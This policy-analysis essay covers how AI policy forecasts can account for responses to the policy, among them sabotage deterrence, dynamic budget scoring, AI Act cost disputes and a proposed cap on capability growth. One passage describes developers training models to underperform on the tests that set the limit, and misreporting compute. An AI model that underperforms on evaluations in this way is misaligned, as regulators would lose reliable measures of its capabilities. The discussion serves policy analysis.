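MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, and they can shut down machines before an attack spreads. Even Stuxnet, a successful cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both countries continued, but more slowly.

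Hendrycks and Khoja point out that today's data centers are large, hot and hard to hide, and that security at most AI companies is weak. But companies built those data centers when they had little reason to expect missile strikes or determined foreign sabotage. If states began to threaten these, developers could spread their training over more sites or move it underground. The current vulnerability of AI projects is therefore a regularity that the policy itself could change. Hendrycks and Khoja expect protection to be slow and expensive, which would still hold the racer back. *Against racing to AGI* warns that once projects are well protected, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes.

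A threat also isn't credible if the state making it has no good reason to carry it out. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford doubts that any country will gain a large enough lead to justify military action. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could quickly turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one.

#### Escalation

An attack on a data center might start a war. Delaney notes that AI systems are closely tied to military and economic power, so the victim may see an attack as broader than the attacker intended. Hendrycks and Khoja favor escalating responses, starting with minor sabotage, so that each side can learn what the other won't tolerate. Critics answer that AI improves gradually, so a racer could take many small steps, none of which seems worth an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. For example, countries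 deter cyberattacks on power grids without saying exactly which attacks would bring a military response.

Other researchers propose ways to reduce the danger without threats of sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint and assurances. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that a country could withstand a crisis instead of having to strike first. Stronger protection would make sabotage less effective, so this strategy conflicts with a MAIM policy of leaving AI projects vulnerable.

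Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. These estimates are his own judgments rather than measured frequencies. Multiplying them gives about a 25 percent chance of MAIM. The result would be 15 percent if each estimate were 10 points lower and 39 percent if each were 10 points higher.

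MIRI asks why states weren't already making such threats in 2025. The lack of attacks can't settle the argument, just as the lack of robberies at Fort Knox can't show whether thieves want the gold. States may not attack because deterrence is working, because they see nothing worth attacking, or because they fear a war.

### A model fitted to smartphone sales

Economists can estimate some payoffs from what people buy. *Who Bears the Costs of Technology Sanctions* does this for the American sanctions on the Chinese company Huawei, which cut its phones off from Google's mobile services and from chips for 5G networks. The paper's model estimates firms' production costs and how much buyers value each feature. The average buyer would pay an estimated $55.90 for Google's services and $275.70 for 5G.

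The model's predictions were broadly consistent with the changes in the market around the time of the sanctions. This is better evidence than there is for any of the race models, because the predictions could have turned out to be wrong. It supports using the model for similar restrictions on phones, which affect features that buyers have already shown they value.

AI chips would be harder to model. How much a buyer will pay for a chip depends on how much it expects to earn from AI and whether it fears another ban. The Chinese government can also tell companies not to buy chips, as it did with Nvidia's in 2025. A model that includes only firms and their customers would need assumptions about how governments respond.

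### Language models as players

Some researchers use language models to play the parts of regulators, companies and users. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), giving users the option of trusting AI only when regulators were effective seemed to make developers and regulators less cooperative. The researchers chose the payoffs in the simulation, so this result is not necessarily a forecast of how real companies would respond. The prompt in *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) also includes the premise that a cautious developer may fall behind its competitors, which is one of the things a forecaster would need to find out.

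The results also depend on which language model is used. *GT-HarmBench* asked models to advise a defense minister on whether to limit autonomous weapons, in a scenario with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits. This is a reasonable test of how the models behave, but it can't show what a real defense minister would do.

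Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-Bench*, cite a review of 35 simulation studies, 15 of which were judged only by whether their results seemed plausible. Their benchmark compares predictions with what happened. They collected 1,233 laws and other policy documents, and human annotators recorded who was affected in 679 cases. Language models predict whether a measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of actors it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each of them. The models can be trained on examples from before 2024 and are tested on later ones.

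Le and colleagues compared a single model given the whole situation with separate agents that each play one actor, including agents that can negotiate. The agents were no better at predicting who would gain or lose than a model trained further on the historical record. They did produce possible bargains and coalitions, which researchers could compare with the commitments real actors made.

The payoffs in *GPS-Bench* are partly observed, since annotators record whether a policy helped or harmed an actor. But the scores cover only the direction of the effect. They leave out its size and the predicted actions and mechanisms, including retaliation. In the benchmark's running example, the American chip controls of October 2022, a model could score well without forecasting China's mineral restrictions or what they would cost.

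The tests on later cases are a fair check of how well the trained model forecasts the effects of familiar kinds of law. The model would have the same difficulty forecasting the effects of a first inspection rule as the forecaster who has only seen both developers skip their tests.

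## Static and dynamic scoring of laws and regulations

Legislators usually want to know the size of a law's effect as well as its direction. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecasts how a bill will affect the federal budget, and the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) estimate the tax provisions. These forecasts, called scores, compare the bill with a *baseline*, a projection of revenue and spending under current law. If a tax cut is due to expire, revenue rises in the baseline, so a bill that extends the cut counts as losing revenue.

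The usual kind of score, called a *conventional* estimate, includes many changes in behavior but holds total economic output fixed. A *dynamic* estimate also lets output, employment and interest rates respond. People often call conventional estimates "static" and assume that they ignore how taxpayers respond, but Lynch and Gravelle (2023), in *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process*, call that label imprecise.

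Suppose investors make $1 trillion a year in profit from selling assets and pay 20 percent of it, or $200 billion, in tax. A bill would raise the rate to 25 percent.

- If nobody responded, the bill would raise $50 billion a year.
- A conventional estimate allows for investors who put off selling. If taxable profits fall to $900 billion, the tax brings in $225 billion, so the bill raises $25 billion.
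- A dynamic estimate adds effects on the whole economy. If weaker investment costs the government $4 billion in other taxes, and a smaller deficit lowers interest rates and saves $2 billion, the bill raises $23 billion.

Here the conventional estimate already includes most of the behavioral response. But holding output fixed can be absurd for some bills. When Congress considered immigration reform in 2006 and 2013, CBO let the labor force grow in its estimates because adding workers was one of the bills' main effects.

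### The tax laws of 2017 and 2025

The 2017 tax law cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent and lowered most individual rates until the end of 2025. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Macroeconomic Analysis of the Conference Agreement for H.R. 1* (2017) estimated that growth would recover about a quarter of the law's cost. In 2025 the House passed a bill that extended many of those tax cuts, added new ones and cut spending. For that bill, the dynamic estimate was higher than the conventional one, as CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO* explains. (CRFB is the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits.)

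| Effect on deficits over ten years | 2017 tax law | House bill of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional estimate | $1,456 billion | $2,416 billion |
| Effect of a larger economy on taxes and non-interest spending | −$451 billion | −$85 billion |
| Effect of higher interest rates | +$66 billion | +$441 billion |
| Dynamic estimate | $1,071 billion | $2,772 billion |
| Average increase in output | 0.7% | 0.5% |

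CRFB's table gives $2,733 billion for the House bill because it leaves out $39 billion of extra spending. These figures exclude interest on the money the government would borrow to pay for the bill. Including that interest raises the estimate from $2,967 billion to $3,399 billion.

The 2025 estimate differed because of interest rates. CBO expected the House bill to raise the rate on ten-year government bonds by an average of 0.14 percentage points. On a debt of $30 trillion, roughly what the government owed in 2025, that would add $42 billion a year in interest once the government had refinanced all of it. In 2017 the debt was about half as large. Differences between the models may also explain some of the contrast, since different staffs made the two estimates eight years apart.

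If CBO had allowed for the House bill's effect on growth but not on interest rates, its estimate would have been $2,331 billion, below the conventional figure. Adding only one response can therefore move a forecast further from the full dynamic estimate. According to CRFB, every estimate that included the bill's effect on interest costs found that the economic responses made the bill more expensive. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The House-Passed Reconciliation Bill* (2025), for example, put the cost at $2.7 trillion conventionally and $3.1 trillion dynamically.

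The dynamic adjustment was smaller for the final law, which the president signed in July 2025. CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* reports that CBO expects growth to save $280 billion through 2034 and higher interest rates to cost $405 billion. Together, these effects raise the law's total cost, including interest on new borrowing, from $4.1 trillion to $4.2 trillion.

### What a dynamic estimate holds fixed

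Dynamic estimates deal with part of Lucas's objection, but they depend on assumptions about what people expect. Most of the individual tax cuts in the 2017 law were temporary. People who knew this had a reason to work more before the cuts expired and less afterward, just as firms in Lucas's example hurry to buy machines while a temporary credit lasts.

JCT used three models that make different assumptions about what people expect. In the first, weighted at 40 percent, people always expect current conditions to continue. In the second, also weighted at 40 percent, they know all future tax rates, wages and prices over their lifetimes. The third, weighted at 20 percent, falls between these extremes. The average is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't evidence of what taxpayers expected. Congress extended most of the cuts in 2025, so anyone who had planned for them to expire would have been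 wrong.

The models with foresight also can't produce an answer if people foresee government debt growing faster than the economy forever. JCT therefore had to assume that the government would eventually stabilize the debt, although the law included no provision for doing so. In one model, the government does this by adjusting benefit payments after 30 years.

In its analysis of the 2025 law, CBO divided households into two groups (CBO 2026). Households that can't borrow or save spend all of any extra income in the year they get it. The rest spend 2 cents a year of each dollar added to their lifetime income, so a single payment of $1,000 leads them to spend $20 more a year. If the payment is permanent and has a present value of $20,000, they spend $400 more a year. The estimate therefore distinguishes temporary from permanent policies, as Lucas wanted.

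Even in a dynamic score of a tax law, CBO assumes that the Federal Reserve follows a fixed rule, moving its interest rate each quarter a fifth of the way toward a target that depends on inflation and unemployment. If the Federal Reserve became more tolerant of inflation, the estimates of growth and interest costs would both change.

### The case against dynamic scoring

Dynamic estimates depend heavily on the model. For the final 2025 law, CRFB lists results ranging from a saving of $2.1 trillion to an extra cost of $1.6 trillion. The $2.1 trillion saving comes from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, whose *The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) forecast that output would be 4.6 to 4.9 percent higher within four years, while CBO's estimate for the final law peaks at 0.9 percent. The Tax Foundation, a research group, found a saving of $1 trillion, but its model leaves out the harm government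 debt does by raising interest rates.

The Congressional Research Service's *Dynamic Scoring for Tax Legislation* (2025) estimates, from evidence on how much people change their work and saving, that growth would recover only about 3 to 8 percent of the revenue lost in an overall tax cut. It finds that many models use larger responses than the evidence supports. JCT's estimate for the 2017 law looks high by comparison, with extra revenue from growth equal to 31 percent of the law's net cost. But that law also ended many deductions, so its net cost may understate how much it changed incentives.

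An estimate with more assumptions also gives politicians more to dispute. Fox Business' *White House pushes back on 'remarkably low' GDP forecasts* describes the White House's complaint in 2025 that CBO underestimated the growth the administration's bill would bring. Conventional scoring draws political objections too. Supporters of dynamic scoring argue that holding output fixed is biased against laws meant to increase it. They have a point, because leaving out an uncertain effect amounts to estimating it at zero.

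Congress and its staff use several safeguards:

- The House requires dynamic estimates only for major bills, mainly those that change revenue or spending by at least 0.25 percent of output in some year. In an economy of $30 trillion, that is $75 billion.
- From 1997 to 2022, Congress used dynamic estimates for information and not to decide whether a bill complied with its budget rules.
- The estimators publish their methods. CBO's central estimate is that an extra dollar of demand raises output by a total of $1.15 over a year, with a low estimate of $0.38 and a high one of $1.90.

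In *Dynamic Scoring*, Elmendorf (2015) drew on his time as CBO's director to recommend dynamic estimates for major proposals, including those on spending as well as taxes.

JCT weakened these safeguards when it stopped publishing a range of estimates. For a tax reform proposed in 2014, it estimated an increase in output of 0.1 to 1.6 percent. Since 2015 it has given a single weighted average without the separate results of each model. Lynch and Gravelle point out that the ranges showed how sensitive the results were.

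### Predicted and actual costs of regulations

Agencies also forecast what a regulation will cost the companies that must comply. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such forecasts with later assessments of 28 rules, mostly American ones on the environment and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 25 rules, it was too high for 12 and too low for 6.

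The total cost of a regulation is the number of times it makes companies do something multiplied by the cost of doing it once. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to install a $1 million filter, for a total of $1 billion. If 300 factories would have installed one anyway and another 100 ignore the rule, the actual cost is $600 million, even though the agency was right about the price of a filter. If someone then invents a filter that costs $700,000, the total falls to $420 million.

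Harrington and colleagues found that agencies misjudged what companies would have done without the rule and wrongly assumed full compliance. When agencies overestimated the cost per unit, unforeseen innovation was often a reason, especially for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. Such rules let companies look for the cheapest method, which an agency can't easily predict.

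The 400 factories that were already clean or ignored the rule also produce no new reduction in pollution, so the agency has overestimated the benefits as well as the costs. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation*, which made 34 comparisons in nine later case studies, found a slight tendency to overestimate both. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023), in *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, drew on 28 studies, but these covered only 13 rules. Researchers choose which rules to study, and those rules may not be typical.

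Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can also exaggerate the bias. Suppose an agency forecasts that two rules will cost $100 million each, and they actually cost $50 million and $150 million. The forecasts were right in total, but the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33 and seem to show that the agency overestimates costs by a third.

These studies mostly count what companies spend on compliance, but a rule can impose other costs. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites research finding that the EU's privacy law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and reduced consumers' benefit from apps by about a third. An estimate that counted only the surviving apps' paperwork costs would have missed these losses.

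### The disputed cost of the EU's AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it estimated in its impact assessment the cost of the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It expected the developer of an average system, costing €170,000, to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Companies using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

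A study ordered by the Commission added up the staff time and other costs of five requirements and arrived at a higher figure, about €29,000 per system, or 17 percent of €170,000. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used the study's figures to forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. It also warned that a small company might have to pay up to €400,000.

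Researchers who had worked on the study replied that the 17 percent was a maximum for a company that did none of the required work already. They also said it applied only to high-risk systems, which the impact assessment estimated to be 5 to 15 percent of AI applications. Most of the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch, and many companies that sell regulated products already have one.

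If a tenth of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, a 17 percent cost on those systems is 1.7 percent of all AI spending. The Commission's figure of about €6,500 for the requirements gives about 0.4 percent. Much of this gap depends on what developers would have done without the law, a difficulty Harrington and colleagues also found in older rules.

The headline costs per system also held several things fixed:

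- **The work.** Each task takes a set amount of time, so companies don't learn to do it faster or buy a standard tool for it.
- **The products.** Developers don't redesign a system to keep it out of the high-risk category, or withdraw it from Europe.
- **Demand.** The Commission expected the law to increase trust in AI, and therefore its use, but the cost per system doesn't depend on how many systems companies sell.
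- **The law.** The 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which the final Act added.

The Center's forecast did include a fall in investment, but a forecast that includes only this response isn't necessarily more accurate, as the House bill's score shows. Researchers can't verify either side's figures for the cost of the Act until companies have complied with the high-risk duties for some time and their actual spending can be measured.

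### If AI does the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, argue that forecasts of AI regulation should stop treating the cost of compliance as fixed. They expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of compliance: attacking other models to find their flaws, running safety tests, watching for incidents, and writing reports for regulators. The same AI progress that creates a need for regulation would then make compliance cheaper.

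Some compliance costs would remain even with automation. Software can't guard a data center's doors, some tests need human participants, and better software can't shorten a mandatory six-month wait before developers release a model's weights. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore expect larger remaining costs than the law professor Paul Ohm, who thinks automation will bring most compliance costs close to zero.

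Suppose AI can do $12 million of the work in a developer's $20 million compliance cost, and makes that work 80 percent cheaper. The total falls to $10.4 million. Even if the automation were free, the total couldn't fall below $8 million, because AI can't do the rest of the work. In the earlier example of developers who shrink training runs to avoid a threshold, the saving to $10.4 million would roughly halve the number of models they shrink, from about 3 to 1.6. A forecast of avoidance therefore depends on the forecast of compliance costs.

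O'Keefe and Frazier support their case with the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 US rule on power plant emissions. Estimates of its cost fell sharply, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. But the Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 and it never took effect, so this example compares forecasts with each other, not with an actual cost.

They also recognize that a legislature takes a risk if it imposes a costly rule now in the hope that AI will soon make compliance cheap. They propose an *automatability trigger*, a clause that delays a rule until AI can do most of the compliance work. In their example, a law against exporting the weights of models that could help someone engineer a pathogen would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that a suitable automated test exists. The test would have to identify covered models with error rates of no more than 1 percent and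 cost developers no more than $10,000 per model.

The trigger would limit costs for small companies as well as large ones, and O'Keefe and Frazier expect it to encourage companies to develop compliance tools. But the developers that the law would regulate may be the companies best able to build the test, and they would have a reason not to build or sell it, because the law can't take effect without it. Independent vendors or public funding for the test would reduce that problem. O'Keefe and Frazier also acknowledge that the harmful ability could arrive before the tool that triggers the law.

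### A template for scoring an AI rule

Analysts can use the budget offices' method to estimate the effects of an AI rule. They start with a figure that leaves out responses to the rule, then add each response separately. Suppose that a rule requires safety tests for large models. Developers would train 40 such models a year without the rule, and the required tests would add $5 million per model to what developers would spend on testing anyway. All the numbers are illustrative.

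| Line | Yearly cost | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Static estimate: 40 models at $5 million each | $200 million | 40 |
| Developers shrink some training runs to avoid the rule | −$20 million to 0 | −4 to −1 |
| Developers withhold some models from the market | 0 to +$60 million | −2 to 0 |
| AI does part of the testing | −$80 million to −$20 million | 0 |
| The regulator asks for more tests as they become cheaper | 0 to +$40 million | 0 |
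| **Total** | **$100 million to $280 million** | **34 to 39** |

The second column is there because a developer's response can lower the cost of a rule by making the rule achieve less. A developer that shrinks its training run saves $5 million in testing and gives up something it values at less than that, so the measured cost falls, but nobody tests the model. In the row for withheld models, customers who can't use the models bear most of the added cost.

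Adding up all the low figures and all the high ones gives the widest possible range, but the true cost is unlikely to be at either end. The lines also depend on one another. If AI makes testing much cheaper, fewer developers will avoid the rule and the regulator is more likely to ask for more, so the forecaster should work out a few consistent combinations as well as the total. A line with no evidence behind it should still be included, with a wide range, because omitting it assumes the response is exactly zero.

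## Checking an AI policy forecast for assumptions the policy would change

A scoring template has a line for each response to a rule, but an analyst still has to work out which responses belong in it. One way is to go through the forecast in this order:

1. Write the forecast as a relation, showing every number that comes from past behavior.
2. Name the people or organizations whose behavior each number summarizes.
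3. Ask what the policy would change in their costs, information or expectations.
4. Ask whether the change is modest compared with past variation.
5. List their best responses, including any they could make before the policy starts.
6. Estimate the effect again, with a range for each response.
7. Name an early observation that would show an assumption failing.

### A limit on growth that starts after 18 months

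Around the start of December 2026, three members of Congress published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would let a center in the Commerce Department hold developers to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs." Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately.

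To forecast the effect, an analyst needs a measure of capability. One is the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, counted in the hours or days a skilled person would need. Suppose that the best models can now do one-day tasks, that this length grows 4× a year without a limit, and that the Act would hold it to 2×. These numbers are illustrative. The forecast for three years after the law passes is then

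task length = 1 day × (growth before the start)^1.5 × (growth after the start)^1.5

In the static forecast, the law reduces the result from 64 days to about 23 (8 × 2.83), or by 65 percent. If the limit took effect immediately, the result would be 8 days.

If the government limited inputs instead of capabilities, the analyst would also need to know how capabilities depend on inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a relationship in which halving the growth rate of compute, for example from two doublings a year (4×) to one (2×), halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Tests on two families of open models were consistent with this theory. But a limit could change that relationship, because developers that can't get more compute have a stronger reason to look for methods that need less.

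The 4× summarizes how many chips a handful of developers buy, how they divide them, and what their researchers work on. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a developer uses 64 percent of its compute for research that makes models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers, a split it could change within months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that developers could keep increasing training compute 5× a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their total compute, even if that total grew more slowly.

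The Act would leave growth legal before the start date but make a head start more valuable. If every developer can grow only 2× a year, one that enters the period with twice its rival's capability can keep that lead for as long as the limit lasts. The emergency orders would discourage rushing, since a developer that rushes may provoke one. Developers also have to guess how strictly the government would use its new power, if at all.

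Nobody can calculate Leeper and Zha's ratio for this policy, because the United States has never limited the growth of AI. AI has grown more slowly before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, so a limit that halved its pace would return it to roughly its historical rate. But in those earlier years developers were going as fast as they could. Under a limit they would be holding back methods they already had, which isn't a modest change, and we can't tell from the record how they would behave.

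### Rushing, evading and catching up

Suppose developers respond to the 18-month delay by ordering chips early, as Chinese companies did before the chip bans, and by moving compute from customers to research. If growth rises to 6× a year before the start, the task length after three years is 14.7 × 2.83, or about 42 days. The reduction falls from 65 to 35 percent.

The three-year figure also leaves out the law's earlier effects. In this case, AI would be more capable with the law than without it for about the first 28 months, because the rush comes first and the limit takes time to offset it. If a legislator is mainly worried about the next two years, voting for the law would increase the capabilities she wants to limit over that period.

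Once the limit applies, developers could try to evade it by misreporting their compute, which is why Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to check how companies use their compute. Developers could also train models to do badly on the tests that define the limit. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests including private tests to make this harder. If evasion lets true growth reach 3× a year instead of 2×, the result is again 42 days, even with no rush beforehand.

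| What developers do | Growth before the start | Growth after the start | Task length after three years | Change from 64 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing different (static forecast) | 4× | 2× | 23 days | −65% |
| Rush before the start | 6× | 2× | 42 days | −35% |
| Evade the limit | 4× | 3× | 42 days | −35% |
| Rush, then evade | 6× | 3× | 76 days | +19% |
| Slow down early because of the law | 3× | 2× | 15 days | −77% |

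A domestic policy may also change how fast foreign developers progress. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American limit would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to imitate and fewer advanced methods to steal. If they are right, a forecast that assumes Chinese companies would progress at the same rate with or without the limit overstates how much the United States would lose relative to China.

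What happens after a limit ends is less clear. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for a developer that has paused. It could catch up to where it would have been, or it could resume at its old rate from where it stopped. The essay predicts something in between. Suppose Congress lifted the limit after three years. A year later, the task length would be 256 days if developers caught up completely and about 90 days if it only resumed growing at 4×. An analyst who reports only the three-year figure leaves out what happens after the limit ends.

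The growth rate of 6× a year also needs checking. A developer that already uses 64 percent of its compute for research can raise that compute to at most 1.56 times its current level without more chips. If task length rises in proportion, it would reach 12.5 days at the start instead of 14.7, which is growth of about 5.4× a year. The law's effect would then be a 45 percent reduction. Extra chips could make up the difference, but Epoch AI's projection assumes that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds a year to the wait for more. So 6× is near the top of the plausible range unless AI speeds up the research itself, which would happen without the law too. Developers would have to reach 8× a year to cancel the limit's effect by the end of the third year.

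Six months after the law passed, the task length would be 2.0 days if progress continued at the old rate and 2.4 days if developers rushed. Measurement error could easily hide that difference, and progress is already accelerating for other reasons. The share of compute that developers use for capability research would be a better early sign. The analyst could write down in advance that a rise of more than ten percentage points within six months of passage would count against the static forecast. Measuring this share requires audited disclosures like those Larsen and Dean propose, which companies could begin before any law.

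### If developers slow down early

Developers might instead slow down before the law requires it, to prepare for the limit or to avoid an emergency order. If growth falls to 3× per year before the limit starts, the task length after three years is 15 days and the reduction is 77 percent. The static forecast would then understate the law's effect.

There is some evidence of early slowing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

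These steps are small compared with the slowdown in the example. To bring growth down from 4× to 3× a year over 18 months, developers would have to give up about 16 weeks of progress. Anthropic's six-week delay is less than half of that. Each 14-day wait probably delays progress by less than 14 days, since older models can still help with research in the meantime. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the takeoff of self-improving AI and a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks. Anthropic is also just one company, and its rivals could use the time to catch up.

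An analyst can't credit the law with all of this slowing either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's steps as voluntary, and the company took them before Congress had passed anything. If developers would slow to 3× for 18 months with or without the Act and then return to 4×, the task length without the law would be 42 days rather than 64. The law would lower it to 15 days, a 65 percent reduction, the same as in the static forecast. The 77 percent reduction is right only if the law causes the early slowing.

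### The trouble with "if the law passes"

The reasons a law passes can affect the outcome as much as the law does. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI at some point, perhaps because progress becomes very fast or because harmful incidents keep happening. In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), her cosponsor Don Beyer cites recent AI incidents as a reason for urgency. Congress is therefore more likely to pass the Act in a future that is already dangerous.

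Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. In half of them, serious AI incidents continue. In every future, the law halves the risk of a disaster within three years, which is the outcome of interest.

| | Incidents continue | Incidents are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of futures | 500 | 500 |
| Futures in which the law passes | 400 | 100 |
| Chance of a disaster without the law | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of a disaster with the law | 20% | 5% |

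The law passes in 500 futures, and 85 of those (80 + 5), or 17 percent, have a disaster. It fails in the other 500, and 80 of those (40 + 40), or 16 percent, have a disaster. A forecaster asked how likely a disaster is if the law passes, and how likely if it doesn't, should say 17 and 16 percent. Both answers are correct, but comparing them makes the law look useless even though it halves the risk.

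A legislator instead needs to compare the 125 disasters that would happen if Congress passed the law in all 1,000 futures with the 250 that would happen if it passed the law in none of them. Balke and Pearl's procedure is designed for this comparison.

The bias can also make a law look more effective than it is. Congress may pass an AI bill only after the main developers have stopped opposing it, and they may stop because they already do most of what it requires. Futures in which the bill passes would then be safer than futures in which it doesn't, even if the law itself achieved nothing.

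Forecasting platforms don't remove this problem. On the website Metaculus, forecasters answering a *conditional pair* give the chance of an outcome if an event happens and the chance if it doesn't. The site then scores the question whose condition came true and annuls the other. Conditional prediction markets do much the same with money, refunding every trade if the condition fails. Both reward the forecaster for saying 17 and 16. Refunds also weaken the incentive to study an unlikely law, since a trader who does the work will probably only get the money back.

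Adding the background to the question helps. If serious incidents continue, the answer is 20 percent if the law passes and 40 percent if it fails. But the person writing the question has to know which background facts matter. Asking just before the vote also helps, because by then everyone knows how many incidents there have been. The cleanest solution is to decide by lottery whether to adopt a policy, as Mexico did when it chose which villages would receive school payments first, but Congress won't do that with a national limit on AI.

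### Timeline forecasts that set policy aside

Many AI forecasts avoid the question of policy by assuming there won't be any that matters. In the AI Futures Project's update of November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown." They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather depend on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

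Several of their methods extend a recent trend. Extending either the current rate of progress or the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives a date by the end of 2027. Extending what employees report about how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their fuller model lets automation accelerate progress, and gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate of how much AI is contributing now. The trends come from a period when developers were racing, so these are tracking forecasts in the same sense as in the Fort Knox example.

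Such a forecast can still be very useful to a policymaker because it shows how much time there is if nobody acts. Suppose Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027. Most of its measures would take effect in September 2028, after every date in the last paragraph. If the forecast is even roughly right, the 18-month delay matters more than the exact limit, and the emergency orders are the only part of the Act likely to be in force in time.

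It can't show what a slowdown would achieve, though. Larsen and Dean separately estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call the estimate rough. The estimate needs the full check, starting with how much more a developer could get from the remaining 15 percent.

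The 2027 forecast also does not give the overall chance that such an AI arrives in 2027. If a forecaster thinks the chance is 70 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30 percent, the overall chance is 52 percent. A reader who quotes only the 70 percent assumes that governments and companies will ignore the warning. Lifland and colleagues hope for the opposite, since they call for a pause or a substantial slowing of AI development in the same post.

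The condition also makes the forecast hard to grade. Anthropic's six-week delay is deliberate but probably not substantial, and people could disagree about a six-month delay. If Leicht is right that very fast progress would prompt a slowdown, futures without a slowdown will tend to be ones where progress was slower anyway. Grading the forecast only in those futures would make the forecasters look too aggressive, even if they were right about what would have happened if nobody had held back.

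*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario with two endings, one with a slowdown and one with a race. This makes the authors' view of the choice explicit and lets critics criticize each ending separately. The scenario accounts for a possible slowdown, but two stories can't establish how much difference it would make.

### Whether a list of responses can justify anything

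A skeptic could say that the check lets analysts reach whatever conclusion they like. The results in the table of responses range from a 77 percent reduction to a 19 percent increase, so an opponent of the Act could emphasize the rush and a supporter could emphasize early restraint.

The static forecast has this problem too, because assuming that nobody responds is also a choice. But the objection is a good reason to limit which responses go on the list. Each response should have a named party with the motive and means to carry it out, and the analyst should work out how large it could be. For example, accounting for the ceiling on reallocating compute lowered the estimated rush from 6× to 5.4× a year. The analyst should also look for responses in both directions, because listing only those that hurt a bill produces an argument against it rather than a forecast. Finally, the analyst should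 publish the static figure beside the revised one and commit to the early observation before seeing any results.

If even an honest range is too wide to settle a vote, legislators can look for a version of the law whose effect depends less on the disputed response. Developers benefit from rushing because the limit applies to growth from whatever level they have reached when it takes effect. Congress could instead count from the day the law passes and allow at most a 23-fold increase over the three years. A developer that had rushed to 14.7 times its original level in the first 18 months could then grow only about 1.5-fold in the next 18, so its head start would be temporary. However, the government would need to measure every leading model reliably on the day of passage, which it may not be able to do before its evaluators have started work.
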